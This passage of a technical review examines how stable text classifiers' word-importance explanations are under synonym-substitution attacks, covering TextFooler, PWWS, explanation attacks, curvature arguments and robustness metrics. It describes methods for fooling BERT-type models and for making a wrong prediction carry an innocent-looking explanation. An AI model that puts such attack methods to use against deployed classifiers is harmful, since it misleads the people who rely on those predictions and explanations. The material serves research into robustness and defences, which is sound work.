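# Same prediction, different explanation: how stable are a text classifier's reasons under adversarial changes?

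## What does it mean for a model to give the same answer for different reasons?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. To find out why a classifier chose a category, researchers use explanation methods, which score how much each word counted towards the choice. The list of scores is the explanation, which many papers call an "interpretation" or an "attribution". Sometimes replacing a few words with near-synonyms leaves the category unchanged but moves the high scores to quite different words, and researchers disagree about what that shows.

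Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, compare three sentiment classifiers, A, B and C, on a positive film review and a copy with some words swapped for synonyms. Model A labels the original positive and the copy negative, and its word scores change completely. Model B labels both positive, but its top-scoring word is "clever" in the original and "cinema", a neutral word, in the copy. When "pesky" replaces "dull" in a negative review, model B does not give "pesky" the weight it gave "dull". It relies on "cinema" again and gets the label wrong. Model C gets every label right, and its high scores stay on the same words or their synonyms.

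Model B gives the same prediction for two nearly identical versions of the first review, but the explanations are very different. This is called an explanation discrepancy. Chen and Ji take it as a sign of weakness because, in their view, a robust model makes the same predictions (the "what") for the same reasons (the "how").

The three models are an illustration, but the same paper also reports a similar measured case. An automated attack changed "treat" to "cure" in the sentence "jacquot's tosca is a treat", about a film of the opera. The paper tested the change on LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word. The LSTM with ordinary training switched from positive to negative. A second LSTM, whose training data had included attacked sentences, stayed with positive, but its highest-scoring word changed from "treat" to "is", which doesn't indicate that a review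 is positive. A third, which Chen and Ji had trained to hold its word scores steady, kept both the label and the reasons. However, "is a cure" isn't clear praise, and a person who saw only the altered sentence might also be unsure how to label it.

### Text classifiers and word-substitution attacks

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, give a standard definition of a classifier as a learned mapping from texts to labels $y_1, \dots, y_K$. For a text $x$, the model computes a probability $P(y_i \mid x)$ for every label and outputs the label with the highest probability. Most explanation methods work on that probability, which can change considerably before the label does.

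A neural network cannot do arithmetic on words, so it first looks up a word embedding for each one, which is a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until words with similar uses have similar lists. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Ordinary embeddings can put words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", near each other because they occur in much the same sentences.

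Research on small, harmful input changes began with images, where an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. This doesn't work well for text because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a slightly shifted embedding seldom corresponds to any word in the vocabulary. Attackers therefore use word-substitution attacks, which replace a few words with near-synonyms so that a reader would, in theory, take the text to mean the same thing. An attack that aims to flip the label is called a prediction attack. Two such attacks recur throughout this literature.

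*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that needs only the model's outputs. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the score of the predicted label drops. Starting with the top-ranked word, it collects up to 50 replacements per word whose cosine similarity to the original exceeds 0.7, using embeddings that other researchers had tuned for synonyms. It discards candidates that have a different part of speech or that, according to a separate sentence-encoding model, change the meaning of the whole sentence too much. If any remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning; if none do, it keeps the one that most reduces the model's confidence and goes on to the next word. On 1,000 IMDB film reviews, TextFooler lowered the accuracy of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters in the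 version tested, from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. The 13.6% is the after-attack accuracy, the share of test examples a model still gets right under attack.

PWWS, the attack of Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database, and swaps names for other names of the same type. For each word $w_i$, it finds the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label, by an amount $\Delta P_i$. It also measures the word's saliency $S_i$, which is the drop in that probability when an "unknown word" symbol replaces the word. The attack then replaces words in descending order of $\mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$, where softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that sum to one, and stops as soon as the label flips. It cut one LSTM classifier's accuracy on IMDB from 84.86% to 2.00% by replacing 3.38% of the words. In one review,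 changing only "funny" to "laughable" turned a positive prediction at 97% confidence into a negative one at 75%.

Replacing a word with a listed synonym can change a text's meaning. WordNet lists "laughable" as a synonym of "funny", yet a film that is "laughable as hell" is not obviously one that is "funny as hell". Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT. They combined human ratings of individual swaps with a probabilistic analysis and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues had reached a much more favourable conclusion, but their judges compared whole sentences, where one odd word is easier to forgive. If an attack changes the text's meaning, it may be appropriate for the model's reasons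 to change too.

### How explanation methods score words

Both attacks include a crude explanation method, which estimates a word's importance by deleting it and measuring the change in score. The methods below are more careful. In them, $F(x)$ is the model's score for one category, given the input $x$.

Gradient saliency is the simplest. The gradient of $F$ records how fast the score would change if one nudged each number in the input, and the method treats a steep slope as a sign of importance. In the normalised form that appears in Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, the score of input number $j$ is

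$$I_j = \frac{|\partial F / \partial x_j|}{\sum_i |\partial F / \partial x_i|}.$$

Each word has many such numbers, so practitioners combine them into a single score, usually the length of the vector they form. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that this length doesn't show whether the word counts for or against the category.

A worse difficulty is that a gradient measures the slope at only one point, and the function may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy network with one input, $x$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency gives no credit to the network's only input, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

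Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from a neutral starting point $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input. For text the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. The score of input number $i$ is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the toy network, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the slope at 20 to 300 points on the path. Chen and Ji used integrated gradients for models A, B and C.

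LIME treats the model as a sealed box and needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. Take the text and make many copies, each with a random selection of its words removed. Run the classifier on every copy. Then fit a simple linear model $g$ that predicts the classifier's outputs from which words are present, and make the copies that most resemble the original count most. Formally, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

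$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big(F(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2 / \sigma^2\big),$$

where $z$ runs over the copies, $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off. A cap on the number of words keeps the result readable. The coefficients of $g$ are the word scores. Because the copies are random, two runs on the very same sentence can give somewhat different scores.

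Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the $n$ words. Let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the words in the subset $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is its average contribution when it joins a subset of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \, \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

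The sum covers every subset without word $i$, which is more than half a million subsets for a sentence of 20 words. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the idea practical with Kernel SHAP. It fits a linear model to partly masked inputs, as LIME does, but weights them so that the coefficients are the Shapley values. They also proved that, among methods that express a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values satisfy all three of these conditions: the scores add up to the model's output, absent features get a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. The theorem does not specify what "absent" means for a word. One can delete the word, mask it or replace it with an average, and the scores depend on the choice.

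Attention weights are different in kind, because the model itself produces them. In a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, each layer updates a word's vector by mixing in information from the other words. The layer compares a "query" vector $q_i$ for the word it is updating with a "key" vector $k_j$ for every word in the text, and turns the results into shares that sum to one:

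$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. A researcher who wants an explanation takes the position that feeds the final classification and reads off how large a share each word has there, usually with an average over the several sets of weights that each layer computes in parallel. It costs almost nothing. Whether it explains anything is another matter: as Madsen and colleagues recount, separate studies of attention have come to contradictory conclusions.

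These methods can disagree even when nobody has tampered with anything. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example in which a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it sets the minimum at every point on the path from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because neither can raise the output without the other. Both answers are defensible. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method in this family relies on assumptions. They also cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical order). "The model's reasons" is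 therefore shorthand for the scores that one method, with one set of choices, gives to one model on one input.

### Four combinations of prediction and explanation

Once a classifier comes with an explanation, an altered input can affect two outputs instead of one. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) works through the possible attacks on this basis, with the class and the explanation changing either jointly or independently. For a small change that ought not to matter, the cases are these:

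| | Explanation kept | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction kept** | Model C: same label, same reasons | Model B: an explanation discrepancy |
| **Prediction flipped** | A wrong label behind a familiar explanation | Model A: the usual result of a prediction attack |

Model B's cell had a definition before anyone filled it with text. Ghorbani and colleagues call the interpretation of a neural network fragile if, for a given image, one can produce another that looks the same to a person and gets the same predicted label, yet receives a substantially different interpretation. They turn this into a search problem. With $I(x)$ for the explanation of image $x$ and $\delta$ for the change to its pixels, the task is to

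$$\text{maximise } D\big(I(x), I(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted label.}$$

Here $D$ measures how much the explanation changes, for instance by counting how many of the original top pixels are no longer in the top group, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to any single pixel. This kind of search is called an explanation attack.

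Under this worst-case definition, one neighbouring input with the same prediction but a very different explanation is enough to make an explanation fragile, even if the explanation is stable under ordinary noise. Fragility is a property of the model and the explanation method together, because $I$ depends on both. Ghorbani and colleagues describe interpretations as fragile and do not say that the classifier is at fault. They are concerned about the practical consequences. If a network classifies a tissue image as malignant and a doctor uses the explanation to decide where to take the biopsy, a shift in the explanation does harm even when the diagnosis is correct.

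Their experiments used only images. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) applied the idea to text, swapping words instead of adding pixel noise, and found that explanations from both LIME and integrated gradients could shift. Similarity is harder to verify in text, because anyone can check whether pixel changes stay under a numerical cap, but deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing requires judgement or another model's estimate of similarity.

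A model can end up in model B's cell, with the same label but a different explanation, in two ways. An explanation attack is designed to produce this result. A prediction attack can produce it by accident, when its word swaps fail to flip the label but still change the scores. In the "treat" and "cure" example, TextFooler, a prediction attack, flipped the label on the LSTM with ordinary training. The LSTM trained on attacked sentences kept its label, but its top word changed.

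The remaining cell, a flipped label with an unchanged explanation, may look like a curiosity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that an attacker can produce it almost at will. Their starting point was a hope that explanations would help to catch attacks, since an ordinary prediction attack on an image tends to leave a visibly odd map of important pixels. So they built an attack with two goals. It looks for an input $x$ within a small distance of the original that minimises

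$$\ell_{\text{prd}}\big(F(x), c\big) + \lambda \, \ell_{\text{int}}\big(I(x), m\big),$$

where the first term measures how far the prediction is from the attacker's chosen class $c$, the second how far the explanation is from a chosen map $m$, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Setting $m$ to the original image's own map gives a wrong answer with an innocent-looking explanation.

In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and four explanation methods, the attack produced its target class in 96% to 100% of trials. The explanation maps stayed close to the originals, with an average distance more than 60% smaller than after an ordinary attack. The attacker needed full access to both the classifier and the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to a "prediction-interpretation gap", meaning that the explanation describes only part of the classifier's behaviour,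 so an attacker can manipulate the prediction and the explanation separately. The weakness persists in newer methods. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that makes classifiers of signals such as heart recordings output a chosen wrong label while the explanation stays consistent with the original class.

If an explanation can stay the same while the prediction becomes wrong, a stable explanation does not prove that the prediction is sound, so model C deserves less automatic credit than the illustration gives it. This also matters for model B, because it is then easier to believe that an explanation can change when the model's way of classifying has hardly changed.

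### What a test of predictions leaves out

A test of predictions compares a model's labels with the correct ones. Models B and C both score two out of two on the positive review and its reworded copy. Their after-attack accuracy is also the same, because it too counts correct labels. The labels don't show whether a model relied on "clever" or "cinema", so no statistic computed from them can reveal this difference.

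A classifier can score well for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the words behind its prediction for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so relying on it improved the classifier's accuracy on them.

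That case was easier than model B's, however, because a single explanation is enough to show that "Posting" is a bad reason. Model B's explanation of the original review looks fine by itself, and only comparing it with the explanation of the reworded copy raises a doubt. Predictions can also expose model B, since it mislabels the second review when "pesky" replaces "dull". A large enough supply of reworded reviews would presumably have revealed that failure without any explanation method. Chen and Ji's illustration suggests that explanations could give an earlier warning, from a review the model still labels correctly. But its three models are imaginary, so whether such warnings come true for real models has to be tested empirically.

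The warning is also only as reliable as the scores it is based on. Model B may have switched from one word to another, or its computation may have barely changed while integrated gradients distributed the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented the method, wrote that they could find no empirical test able to tell a misbehaving model from a misbehaving explanation method, so they argued from axioms instead. Chen and Ji place the reliability of explanation methods outside the scope of their paper, so their conclusion about model B assumes that the scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computed.

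## How can a word's importance change when the output does not?

A word's importance can change while the output stays the same because an explanation contains more numbers than the output. For a 20-word review, a classifier produces one score for "positive", while the explanation gives each word its own number. Even when a method requires those 20 numbers to add up to the score, as integrated gradients does, many different sets of numbers have the same total. How easily a change of wording changes the explanation depends on the shape of the function the model has learned and on the explanation method.

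### Why the gradient can turn while the output stands still

Gradient saliency is the easiest place to see this. Let $F(x)$ be the model's score for an input $x$, and let $\delta$ be a small change to that input. Then, approximately,

$$F(x+\delta) - F(x) \approx \nabla F(x) \cdot \delta, \qquad \nabla F(x+\delta) - \nabla F(x) \approx H(x)\,\delta.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is how fast the slope for input number $i$ changes as input number $j$ changes, so $H\delta$ approximates how much the gradient changes when $\delta$ is added to the input. If $\delta$ is at right angles to the gradient, their dot product is zero and the output barely moves, but $H\delta$ can still be large. For a 20-word review with 300 numbers per word, there are 5,999 independent directions at right angles to the gradient.

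At the point $(1, 1)$, the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ has an output of 1 and a gradient of $(1, 1)$, so the two inputs are equally important. Moving to $(1.1, 0.9)$, at right angles to that gradient, lowers the output by only 1%, to 0.99. But the gradient becomes $(0.9, 1.1)$, which makes the second input more than 20% more important than the first.

Ghorbani and colleagues use this argument to explain why their attacks on image explanations work. In a linear model, $F(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so no attack can change it. They then add a single non-linear function, $F(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, and calculate the relative change in the importance of each input:

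$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

If an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. This sum grows with the number of inputs, which is why Ghorbani and colleagues blame high dimensionality as well as non-linearity. But $w \cdot \delta$ is the same for every input, so all the scores grow or shrink together and keep their ranking. In this model, the direction that most changes the explanation also most changes the prediction.

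Once the network has a hidden layer, the direction that most changes the output differs from the direction that most changes the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues show this for a network $F(x) = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$ whose weight vectors $w_j$ are at right angles to one another. The gradient is a mixture of all the $w_j$, but the step that changes the gradient most lies along just one of them. They also compared the two directions on 1,000 small photographs and concluded that fragility of the explanation can be orthogonal to fragility of the prediction.

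Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. The gradient of a ReLU network can still change, although the Hessian argument, taken literally, would predict that it never does. The network is made up of flat pieces that meet at creases. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at a crease, so a tiny push can change the gradient if the input is close to a crease. To find that push, attackers usually replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, search for a good $\delta$, and then test it on the original network.

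### Curvature, and what smoothing does to it

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric argument. All the inputs that produce the same output form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. As an input moves along the surface, the output stays the same, but the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends.

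Their theorem covers networks that use softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, a rounded version of ReLU that gets sharper as $\beta$ grows. Let $h$ be the gradient rescaled to length one, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs with the same output. Provided that the gradient does not come too close to zero in between,

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0),$$

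where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. Two inputs can look almost identical and still be far apart along a crumpled surface. The result is an upper limit, so it guarantees stable explanations where curvature is low but does not prove that they must be unstable where it is high.

Experiments suggest that an explanation can be manipulated while the output stays nearly the same. Dombrowski and colleagues altered photographs so that their explanations matched an arbitrary target, such as giving a photograph of a dog the explanation of a cat picture. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. Keeping the outputs nearly constant is a stricter condition than keeping the label, because the model's confidence must also stay about the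 same.

Since the limit is proportional to $\beta$, they proposed $\beta$-smoothing. The original network still makes the prediction, but the explanation comes from a copy that uses softplus, with $\beta$ around 1, instead of ReLU. On manipulated images, lowering $\beta$ restored the original explanation. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations were also much less successful. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the explanations of many noisy copies of the input, gave similar protection but took more computation. However, the smoothed copy is not the network that made the prediction, so some of the stability may come from explaining a smoother function.

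A follow-up avoided this problem by changing the network itself. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with softplus, a penalty on large weights and a penalty on the Hessian. They then added random noise to the images and measured the correlation between the explanations before and after (1 means no change in pattern):

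| Explanation method | Ordinary network | Low-curvature network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The experiment is stronger evidence for the curvature account than the theorem is, because reducing the curvature made all three kinds of explanation steadier. But it tested random noise, and a deliberate attack would be harder to withstand. The choice of explanation method also mattered more than the training. On the ordinary network, switching from gradients to layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network one layer at a time using fixed rules, raised the correlation by 0.59. Retraining raised the correlation for gradients by 0.41.

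Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, still name irregular gradients as the root cause of unstable explanations. They point out that standard training does not constrain gradients with respect to the input, which may help explain why trained networks are so curved. According to a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), if realistic inputs occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, one can fix a function's values everywhere on that surface and still freely choose its slopes at right angles to the surface. Two models could therefore agree on every realistic input but have very different gradients.

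Myana and colleagues adjust the explanation method instead of the network. At each point on the path from the baseline, they divide the change in output among the inputs using softmax weights based on the squared gradients. Raising the temperature, $\tau$, makes these weights more equal. They prove a limit on how far the explanation can move, and the part of that limit that comes from shifting weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$. In their tests on image models, the explanations were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. However, a method that gave every input the same weight would also be very stable, but useless. Their method still performed about as well as the best alternatives on tests of whether the top-scoring pixels matter to the model.

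### What is different about text

The argument so far assumes that $\delta$ is tiny and that the attacker can choose its direction. Neither holds for words. Replacing "clever" with a synonym is a jump in embedding space. For a jump of any size, the approximation for the gradient becomes an exact sum along the line between the two points,

$$\nabla F(x+\delta) - \nabla F(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\,\delta \, dt,$$

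if the second derivatives exist. The curvature along the whole line counts, including stretches that correspond to no text and that the model never met in training.

An attacker can only use the synonyms on the list, so it can't pick a direction exactly at right angles to the gradient. The direction doesn't have to be exact, because the output can move as long as the label stays the same. The attacker also has many combinations to try. With 50 candidates for each of five words, plus the option of leaving each word alone, there are about 345 million versions of the sentence.

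The path that integrated gradients follows passes through points between words that correspond to no real word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far the points on this path lie from the nearest real word. For BERT on short film reviews, the average distance was 0.302. They reduced it to 0.173 with a path that stays closer to real words, and their explanations did better than those of standard integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that integrated gradients scores depend partly on how the model behaves at points that have no bearing on any text. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) is motivated by the same problem. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) adds that the standard path moves every word towards the baseline at once, so the rest of the sentence loses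 its meaning while the method is scoring one word. It instead moves one word at a time and leaves the others intact.

Because a word swap changes the input in a discrete step, explanations can change even when the model has no curvature. Suppose a model adds up its word scores, and two words contribute 2.0 and 1.0. One substitution lowers the first score to 1.5 and another raises the second to 1.5. The total is still 3.0, but the two words now contribute equally. The gradient is constant here, so gradient saliency would show no change, whereas integrated gradients would show the new scores. Tiny changes to pixels would shift the contributions only slightly, but a word swap can shift them a lot.

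Texts also often express the same judgement more than once. A favourable review may call a film "clever", "funny" and "a delight", and any one of these might be enough for the model to label the review positive. When several words support the same label, the model can produce nearly the same output without some of them.

### Two words that carry the same evidence

A model with just two words shows how this works. Suppose that the score for "positive" is the larger of two word scores:

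$$F = \max(\text{clever}, \text{cinema}).$$

In the original review, "clever" scores 2.0 and "cinema" scores 1.9, so $F$, the larger of the two, is 2.0. The standard logistic formula, $1/(1 + e^{-F})$, gives a probability of 0.88. Replacing "clever" with a synonym that scores 1.8 makes "cinema" the higher-scoring word, so $F$ falls to 1.9. The probability barely changes, to 0.87, even though a different word now determines it.

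Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero scales both scores up together, from $(0, 0)$ to $(2.0, 1.9)$. "Clever" has the higher score throughout, so the slope is 1 for "clever" and 0 for "cinema", and the explanation is $(2.0, 0)$. After the swap, "cinema" has the higher score throughout, so it gets all the credit and the explanation is $(0, 1.9)$.

Shapley values average over the two orders in which the words can arrive. If "clever" comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 2.0. If it comes second, it raises it only from 1.9 to 2.0. Its value is therefore

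$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2.0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) = 1.05,$$

and for "cinema" the same calculation gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.95$. After the swap, the synonym gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.90$ and "cinema" gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1) = 1.00$.

Two simpler methods complete the picture. Each pair gives the score of "clever" or its synonym first, then that of "cinema":

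| Method | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Drop in score when one word is deleted | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1) |
| Integrated gradients | (2.0, 0) | (0, 1.9) |
| Shapley values | (1.05, 0.95) | (0.90, 1.00) |

The first lesson is that when evidence is redundant, a model's reasons can change without changing its output. "Cinema" could already support the same prediction before anyone edited the review, but the output didn't show this. This redundancy makes the toy model's explanation easy to flip but its prediction hard to flip, because an attack on the prediction would have to weaken both words to lower the score.

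The size of the switch also depends on the explanation method. For the same model and the same swap, the changes in both scores add up to 3.9 with integrated gradients and 0.20 with Shapley values. The top word changes under all four methods, so comparing only the top words would hide this difference.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree here, as they did over the smaller of two inputs, because the function is not linear. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that integrated gradients, deletion and Shapley values all give the same scores on a linear model with a zero baseline. If the toy model added the two words' values instead of taking the larger, the scores from all three methods would change from $(2.0, 1.9)$ to $(1.8, 1.9)$, and the output and the score for "clever" would both fall by 0.2.

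### Why some methods jump and others slide

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) notes that $\max(x, y)$ is continuous everywhere but has no derivative on the line $x = y$, where the two words' scores are equal. The swap moves the input across this line. Even if "clever" fell only from 1.91 to 1.89, integrated gradients would still move all the credit to the other word, while no Shapley value would change by more than 0.015.

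Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) proved in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that importance scores can change while the output stays the same in networks that use ReLU or maximum functions. Their example is the absolute difference between two input values, $F = |y_1 - y_2|$. The output is the same at $(1, 1 + \epsilon/2)$ and $(1, 1 - \epsilon/2)$, but the score of the first value flips from $-1$ to $1$, however small $\epsilon$ is. They also proved that if the gradient changes smoothly, the change in each score is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

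Smoothing the toy model has the same effect. Replacing the maximum with a smooth version, $\ln(e^{\text{clever}} + e^{\text{cinema}})$, changes the integrated gradients from $(1.02, 0.93)$ to $(0.88, 0.97)$, close to the Shapley values. But both words contribute at once in the smoothed model and not in the original, so the steadier explanation is accurate only for the smoothed model.

Methods that remove words have a stability guarantee that does not require smoothing. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) studied such methods, including LIME, deletion and Shapley values. They assume that the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input, so its slope can change abruptly but the output cannot jump. If the method replaces the missing words with fixed values, the same limit applies to the output on any subset of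 the words. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two such outputs, so it can change by at most $2L$ times the change in the input. If the method instead replaces the missing words with words that are likely in context, the guarantee also requires that the likely words don't change abruptly when the remaining ones do.

For text, this guarantee is weaker than it looks. It measures input changes by distance in embedding space, where near-synonyms may be far apart, and $L$ can be large in a deep network. The guarantee rules out the sudden jump in the two-word example, but a removal-based explanation can still change a lot after an ordinary word swap.

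When an attack changes the label, the explanation must change too, at least for methods whose scores add up to the model's score for a label. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared the explanations for both the old and the new label before and after an attack. It proved that when the label flips, the total change in the explanation, averaged over the two labels, is at least half the original gap between the labels' scores. Earlier attacks that flipped the label and seemed to leave the explanation intact had compared explanations for only one label. When the label stays the same, there is no corresponding upper limit on how much the explanation can change. The scores must still add up to roughly the same total, but the credit can move freely between the words.

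## How is the robustness of explanations defined and measured?

To measure how robust an explanation is, researchers have to decide which rewordings count as small, how to compare two lists of word scores, and what to do when a rewording changes the label. These choices vary between researchers and can greatly affect the results. For example, with the same classifier, explanation method and search procedure, an explanation attack can succeed nearly always or almost never, depending on the measure used to compare explanations.

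### The largest change and the steepest change

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, gave one of the first definitions for text. Let $A(s)$ be the explanation of a text $s$, and let $\tilde s$ be a reworded version. The robustness of the explanation is

$$r(s) = 1 - \max_{\tilde s}\, d\big[A(\tilde s), A(s)\big],$$

where the maximum runs over all nearby texts that get the same predicted label as $s$. For the distance $d$ they use the Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC), which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship:

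$$d = 1 - \frac{1 + \mathrm{PCC}}{2}.$$

This distance is 0 if the two explanations' scores are perfectly correlated, 0.5 if they have no linear relationship, and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. A robustness of 0.5 therefore means that, in the worst case found, the old scores were of no use for predicting the new ones, not that half the explanation survived.

One of their examples is a news item about Romania offering Donald Rumsfeld a site for a US military base. After a few substitutions, the classifier still predicts "World" with 97% confidence, but the correlation between the explanations is −0.07, so $r$ is at most 0.465. However, one substitution replaces "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which changes who the story is about. The definition doesn't penalise this, because every text in the neighbourhood counts equally.

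A second paper from the same group tries to correct the problem. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, divide the distance between the explanations by the distance between the texts:

$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s \in N(s)} \frac{d\big[A(\tilde s), A(s)\big]}{d_s(\tilde s, s)}.$$

Again, only texts with the same predicted label count. $N(s)$ is the neighbourhood of $s$, and $d_s$ is the distance between two texts. The formula is based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a function's change in output to its change in input. A high $k$ means that a slight rewording can change the explanation a lot, so lower values of $k$ are better, unlike $r$, for which higher values are better. The average of $k(s)$ over all texts in a dataset describes the dataset as a whole.

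Their example of a news item about Intel shows why the division is useful. Two attacks changed its explanation by nearly the same amount, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.28. One produced readable English, including "expected to launch a specification", while the other produced "expected to insert a dies that summing support". Under the definition based on $r$, the two results would be almost equally serious, but $k$ is 20 for the readable version and 4 for the garbled one.

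$d_s$ is the hard part to measure, and Ivankay and colleagues propose several distances for it. One uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a vector, and compares the two vectors by cosine similarity. Another uses the relative increase in perplexity after rewording, where perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. They also count new grammatical errors. Each distance puts $k$ on a different scale, so a $k$ based on perplexity is not comparable with one based on sentence vectors. If the reworded text is more fluent than the original, the perplexity distance is negative and the ratio becomes meaningless.

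### Checking the constant on a four-word sentence

The smallest example in the paper changes "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key". A sentiment classifier labels both sentences negative, with 99% and 95% confidence. The correlation between the explanations is −0.05, so

$$d = 1 - \frac{1 - 0.05}{2} = 0.525.$$

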